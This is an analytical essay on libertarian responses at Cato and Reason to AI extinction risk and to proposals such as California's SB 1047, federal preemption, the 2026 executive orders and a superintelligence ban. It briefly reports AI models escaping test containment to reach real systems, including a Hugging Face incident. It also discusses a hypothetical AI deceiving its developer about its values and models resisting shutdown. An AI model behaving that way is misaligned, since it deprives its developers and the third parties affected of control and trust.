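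Reasonable care is a much lower standard than superhuman foresight. Courts have applied it for centuries, and under the bill they would have considered how a company's precautions compared with those of its competitors. Brookings argues that existing liability law already required such care, and that the bill largely spelled out what that care meant. A libertarian could fairly ask why anyone needed a new law in that case, but the bill would also have added duties that applied before any harm occurred, including outside audits, whistleblower protection and publication of the safety plan.

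Critics had said SB 1047's shutdown rule would by itself put an end to open models, because developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers. The final text limited the rule to models and copies under the developer's control. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Wiener made the clarification in response to concerns about open models.

Brookings nevertheless concedes part of Reason's case, that the bill would make open release harder if a jury decided that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was careless. The loss to startups and universities is a serious reason to oppose the bill if catastrophe is very unlikely, but if it is fairly likely, a developer's inability to recall an open model is a reason for the restriction. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported the bill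 partly because open models create risks of irreversible harm.

Brian Chau attacked the motives behind SB 1047. His guest article for Reason, *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, warned in its subtitle of unintended consequences for the whole nation. In his newsletter, From the New World, Chau called the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, an extremist organization because it thought AI research was likely to cause human extinction, and he concluded that the bill was "designed to harm AI research itself". That doesn't follow, since people who fear extinction can write a moderate bill, and this one would have let companies train models of any size if they took the required precautions.

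The newsletter also objected to the proposed Frontier Model Division, an agency that would have charged developers fees. When legislators removed the agency, a later post on From the New World said it was gone "in name only". This was partly right, because the final bill would have created a nine-member board and let another state agency change the computing thresholds from 2027 with the board's approval. But the $100 million minimum would have stayed in the law, so officials could not have extended the rules to small startups on their own.

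Cato appears to have published nothing devoted to SB 1047.

The late amendments also weakened the bill's protection against extinction, which its libertarian critics rarely mentioned. According to Brookings, they stopped California's attorney general from suing over careless practices before harm was imminent or had happened. The penalty for a first violation was at most 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, which would be $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing. Courts could also award damages, but they couldn't do so after human extinction. A reader who takes doom seriously could therefore reasonably think the final bill did too little.

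Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 differed from Reason's objections to it. Fortune (2024) reported his complaint that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. But he also warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. That second objection holds even if doom is likely, and it would support covering more models.

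### State laws and the national market

Newsom was open to California acting alone. He wrote in his veto message that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*. Many opponents of the bill wanted to stop states from regulating AI on their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July.

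Libertarians have reasons both to support and to oppose letting states regulate AI. Strong state governments limit the power of Washington, and people can compare the results of different laws and move away from bad ones. Letting states try different approaches is also a kind of trial and error, which Bailey recommends for the technology itself. But one large state can impose costs on companies and customers across the country who have no vote there. Nicastro (2025), in *Will Trump Embrace the AI Future or Succumb to His Protectionist Impulses?*, contrasted the danger of a single federal rule with that of "a costly labyrinth of state regulations". He reported that Adam Thierer had told a Cato forum the previous December to expect the "mother of all patchworks".

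One way to divide the work is to let states regulate how people use AI and leave its development to Congress. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues that the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce points this way, and that states should go after harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud. Huddleston's comparison with Airbnb works similarly. Trump also backed a national approach in an executive order of December 11, 2025, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The text in the Federal Register includes the complaint that state laws sometimes regulate beyond their borders. (Huddleston's warning about presidents who act before Congress does would apply to Trump as much as to Biden.)

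This division works well for fraud but badly for catastrophe, because a model trained in Texas could kill people in California even if no one there used it. Wiener's bill would have applied to any company that served Californians, wherever it was based. Fortune (2024) reported that he used this point against the "tired argument" that companies would leave the state. But it also supports the critics' complaint that California would be making rules for the whole country.

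Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced his own, according to Kohler. The AI company Anthropic took a similar view of California's milder 2025 bill, preferring federal rules but saying in CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". But the White House saw that bill as another reason to block state laws, Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*.

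Many people on both sides would prefer a national rule, but they disagree about what should happen until there is one. People who think doom is very unlikely see little risk in waiting for Congress, while those who think it fairly likely see much more. Huddleston's positions leave the second group few options, because she objects to rules made by presidents and wants Congress to override many state rules. At the same Cato forum, Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the House task force on AI, said there was "not a high degree of confidence in Congress acting".

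## What government role they accept against extinction risk

Almost all of these writers accept some regulation of AI, but it is much harder to find one who accepts it as a way of preventing extinction. Someone asked what government should do about a danger from AI could give four answers:

1. No new rules. Legislators should leave the matter to companies and their customers.
2. Existing law, applied to actual harms. Prosecutors and courts should use the laws they have against people who do damage with AI.
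3. New rules once a specific danger appears. Legislators should wait until they know what goes wrong, then write rules for it.
4. Preventive rules now. Governments should require precautions before the failure has happened anywhere.

Huddleston starts from existing law, and her November 2023 Cato Institute essay leaves open "what — if any — significant harms are unaddressed" by it. Her June comments go a little further by making an exception for uses of AI likely to cause catastrophic and irreversible harm. Such a rule could take effect before the first disaster, and it is probably the closest Cato came to accepting prevention in 2023. But a system that has escaped its makers isn't clearly a "use" of AI, and her silence about extinction doesn't show that she would have extended the exception to it. Inserra's exception for autonomous weapons also concerns one particular use.

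Bailey made the firmest call for a ban in *Debate*, a pair of opposing essays in Reason's May 2023 issue. He took the pro-regulation side, but wanted to ban only real-time facial recognition by government agents. He cited China, where police had used some of the country's 500 million cameras to find people who joined protests against COVID lockdowns. He also endorsed a United Nations report's call for moratoriums on such technology "until it is ensured that their use cannot violate human rights". That standard is stricter than the pause letter's, which he later said would take nearly perfect foresight to meet. He could reply that he was asking for a new rule against a known danger, since the abuse in China had already happened. He could also say that his ban restrained officials and not inventors, but that means it wouldn't cover a dangerous system in private hands.

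### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson wrote the opposing essay. He had left graduate school in 1983, dazzled by reports that machines were almost ready to replace people, and spent nine years on AI research. Those reports were wrong, and in 2023 he thought human-level AI was still probably many decades away. He was willing to hold AI to the same rules as people in similar roles, such as rules against giving medical advice without enough expertise. But he objected to regulating AI more heavily than comparable humans, for four reasons.

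He argued that AI is basically math and software, and that governments mostly leave software alone unless it controls something dangerous, such as a plane or a bank. Developers already test and monitor software more closely than most products because it is cheap to do. Software failures mainly hurt the firm that sells the software and its customers, whereas regulation works best at protecting third parties. Rules to prevent failures also work best when officials have a clear idea of the typical failure and its context, and nobody had one for future AI.

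The main argument Hanson could find on the other side was a scenario called "foom", in which an AI able to manage one building tries to improve itself and, within perhaps an hour, can conquer the world. Hanson pointed out that several things have to go wrong at once. The AI must find changes that multiply its abilities by billions, which no system has ever done. It must be an agent with goals of its own, although firms can profit without building agents. Its values must also change beyond recognition along the way. He granted that all this was possible but thought the combination too extreme to worry about much yet.

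He then considered a milder case, in which a clever AI deceives its developer about its values and slips out of control without any explosion in ability. He compared this to a military coup, which is bad for the country that suffers it but, in a world of many countries, "not especially bad for the rest of the world". He added that no one can do much to prevent a coup long before knowing what the country or its army will look like. He concluded that future AI might fail in new ways and that "we may then want new control regimes", but that it made no sense to design them before knowing much about the failures. Bailey quoted this conclusion in July and added, "He's right." Both men therefore held that new rules should wait for a specific danger.

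The coup comparison works only if a rogue AI has rivals of roughly equal strength that people can rely on. In *AI Risk Again*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson makes the related argument that a large organization is already a kind of superintelligence compared with one person, and that competition between organizations limits how much their leaders can take for themselves. He grants that slow biological humans may find it harder to control future ventures run by faster, more competent machines. A rogue AI also differs from a general who seizes power because it might not need people to grow food and pay taxes.

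### When the waiting would end

Hanson named no incident or test result that would justify new rules. By his standard, officials would need to know the typical failure and its context, and the containment failures of 2026 partly provide that information. Londoño explains that testers at Anthropic and Meta had accidentally given models internet access in exercises meant to run without it. Anthropic's model then reached real systems and treated them as part of the exercise. OpenAI's model carried out a more complex attack than its testers had intended, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

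These incidents also weaken two of Hanson's other reasons. The failures happened during the laboratory testing that he thought would keep software safe, and Hugging Face was a third party, the kind of victim he thought regulation protects best. Officials now know enough to write at least a narrow rule, such as one requiring developers to isolate their tests and report any escape.

Officials know much less about how a superintelligence would fail than about how weaker systems do, which is a problem for Hanson's argument. If the failures of weak systems show how strong ones will fail, officials can start writing rules from the incidents they already have. If not, the first informative failure may be irreversible.

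Waiting could still be the better choice, depending on how bad early rules would be. As a rough illustration, suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, and well-informed rules would cut that to 5 percent. Waiting produces such rules only if a survivable failure comes first and legislators then act in time. If the chance of such a failure is 70 percent, and the chance that legislators then act in time is 50 percent, waiting succeeds 35 percent of the time and cuts the risk by an average of 0.35 × 5 = 1.75 percentage points. Leaving costs aside, rules written today would do better if they were more than 35 percent as effective as the later ones. Hanson could reply that today's rules would be useless or harmful, since nobody can guard against an unknown failure.

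Governments can also start with partial rules, such as requiring developers to report test results and accidents. These reports can help reveal the failure modes that Hanson wanted to understand first, so his argument supports such rules at least as much as it opposes them. Yet Bailey, who endorsed the argument, opposed the reporting rules in the Biden order.

### Two smaller concessions

In her House testimony, Huddleston said that Congress "might develop a similar regime" to the red-teaming rules in the Biden order. She was discussing who had the authority to make such testing compulsory, and wasn't recommending it. The same sentence refers to the "accompanying consequences of such a permissioned approach", and she went on to say that the proposals in Congress raised their own concerns about innovation and speech.

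Chilson ends his Reason review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by asking for "thoughtful governance that addresses real risks", and lists cybersecurity, misuse and economic disruption. He leaves out extinction, which he evidently doesn't count as a real risk. Some rules against the dangers he lists would help prevent it anyway. Better-defended computer networks, for instance, are harder for both criminals and a rogue AI to break into.

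Chilson also objects to what prevention would involve. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to oversee anyone with more than eight of the most advanced AI chips, to make AI research a crime, and to destroy rogue data centers, by airstrike if necessary. He calls this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". A worldwide ban would need surveillance and force on a scale that libertarians have good reason to fear. But governments could require a company to test its shutdown controls without doing any of that, so his objection doesn't apply to the milder preventive rules.

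### Two test cases

Suppose first that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Making one is already a crime in the United States, so police could arrest the amateur before anyone died if they found out in time. But the threat of prison would do little to deter someone willing to die. People who want to wait for a specific danger before adding new rules have to decide what counts as one. Testers can measure how much a model helps untrained people, and if a bad test result counts, the rules could be in place before the first attack. If only an attack counts, most of humanity would probably survive to write the rules, but many people would already have died.

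If a developer can't reliably shut its model down, little existing law applies until the model does some damage. A preventive rule, like the one in SB 1047, would require the developer to have a working way to shut the model down beforehand. Waiting is most dangerous in this case, because the first serious failure might be the loss of control itself.

None of these writers has answered both questions directly. The table gives their likely answers.

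| Writer | A model helps an amateur make a biological weapon | A developer can't reliably shut its model down |
|---|---|---|
| Huddleston | Prosecute the amateur, and perhaps add a rule for this use (inferred) | Voluntary standards, unless a gap in the law becomes clear (inferred) |
| Hanson | Perhaps regulate, since the victims are third parties (inferred) | Leave it to the developer for now, since it is too early to design controls (stated in 2023 for loss of control) |
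| Bailey | Learn from weaker models, then consider rules (inferred) | The same (inferred) |
| Chilson | Some governance of misuse (inferred) | No special rule, since he doubts the danger (inferred) |
| Londoño | Voluntary testing before release (inferred from his views on cyberattacks) | Contain tests better and keep developing (stated for loss of control in testing) |

The biological case is harder for libertarians if the model is open, because nobody can recall the copies. Huddleston (2026), in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, warned that blocking competitive open models in the United States would harm its AI industry. A law could limit this harm by restricting only the open models that fail a test for biological weapons.

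### Responses to the proposals of 2026

In the spring of 2026, new models could find and exploit software flaws quickly and cheaply, and some Trump officials wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug". Londoño replied that May with *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), published in the Washington Examiner. He rejected licensing but supported the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models before launch under voluntary agreements with most of the leading companies. He called it an "early alert system" for the government and the public.

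This is the clearest case of a Cato author accepting a government role before harm occurs. Companies can refuse, so it isn't a preventive rule, and the most careless company may be the most likely to refuse. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Under a purely voluntary system, a developer could still release a model that testers had found to resist shutdown.

President Trump signed an order on June 2 that built on the voluntary approach. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the order directed agencies to set up a framework for developers to give the government access to models before release. Later that month the government used export controls against Anthropic. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, described a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of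 a model that can find security flaws.

Cato's writers responded by asking for limits on the government. A July post from the Cato Institute (2026) called the order's process "supposedly" voluntary and warned that an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration would probably punish companies that politicians disliked. When the administration reportedly decided not to publish its testing framework, *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) objected to the secrecy. The next day, the headline of a Cato Institute news release, *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), predicted that such a framework "Won't Reassure Anyone". In October, *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) warned that the government's power to sanction AI companies had few clear limits and put protected speech at risk.

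These are good objections even for someone who fears extinction. A testing system can't alert the public if nobody is allowed to see how it works, and companies will be reluctant to volunteer information that officials might use against them. But the objections support clear, published rules at least as much as they support having no compulsory rules.

Londoño goes further in his August post on Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a pause. He takes loss of control seriously, "especially at the testing stages", and wants evaluators to build better-contained tests. He blames the Anthropic and Meta incidents on human error, and argues that a pause would let attackers catch up with the people defending computer systems. The argument about attackers is strong for cybersecurity, where defenders can use a powerful model to find and repair flaws first, but weaker for a model that its own developer can't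 control. As for human error, safety rules exist largely because people make mistakes, and Londoño gives no reason to think every company will fix its tests without being required to.

Londoño makes a stronger case about Sanders' other example, new viruses that scientists made with the help of AI. These viruses infect bacteria, and they overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus, so they might lead to treatments for drug-resistant infections. The same skills could still help someone design a virus that infects people.

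Cato's other writers changed their positions less. In September, Huddleston (2026) addressed AI doom directly in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, arguing that there were better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. Two weeks later, in the blog post *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, Schlott (2026) was suspicious of how suddenly people had become "very populist and passionate" about the issue. Several containment failures in one summer are a good reason for concern to rise suddenly, though sudden passion can also mislead people.

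Reason's writers opposed the bans that Sanders proposed. In March 2026, Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* attacked a proposal by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on building data centers, partly on the grounds that it would help China. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced development until a new regulator has rules in place. The ban would cover AI well short of what most people call superintelligence.

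Del Schlangen criticized the bill in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill would outlaw any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say today's models can already automate such research, so by their own account the bill would make existing systems illegal. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. He adds that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement" (AI repeatedly designing better AI), although Casar presents the bill as a way to ban it.

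Better drafting could supply the missing definition, and a supporter of a pause may want the bill to cover today's most advanced models. Schlangen's more basic objection is that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. As a general principle, this objection would rule out every preventive law against extinction. Few people apply it to biological weapons, which are illegal to possess even if nobody releases them.

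Schlangen's article also contains evidence relevant to Hanson's condition. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. That is far slower than an explosion within an hour, but AI is now speeding up the development of AI, and someone waiting for a specific danger should say how much faster that development would have to get.

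By November, Londoño (2026) was asking for legislation, calling for "sensible, light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns" in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. His emphasis had changed since May, when he defended voluntary testing, though the phrase doesn't commit him to any rule to prevent extinction.

No Cato or Reason author appears to have defended a compulsory preventive rule against extinction risk. Reason did invite the investor Jaan Tallinn, who supported the 2023 pause, to discuss the pause letter with Hanson as a guest in *Is It Time To Hit 'Pause' on Artificial Intelligence Research?*

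One of Cato's authors uses the concept of market failure, which could support such a rule. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) would reserve new governance for clear market failures affecting AI's adoption and research, or for cases where legal uncertainty holds back development. (FINRA is a private body that oversees American stockbrokers.) Economists usually count harm to outsiders as a market failure, and extinction would be the most extreme case, since a company that risks everyone's life keeps any profits but would bear only a tiny share of the loss. Frazier's own test, however, is about helping people to build and use AI.
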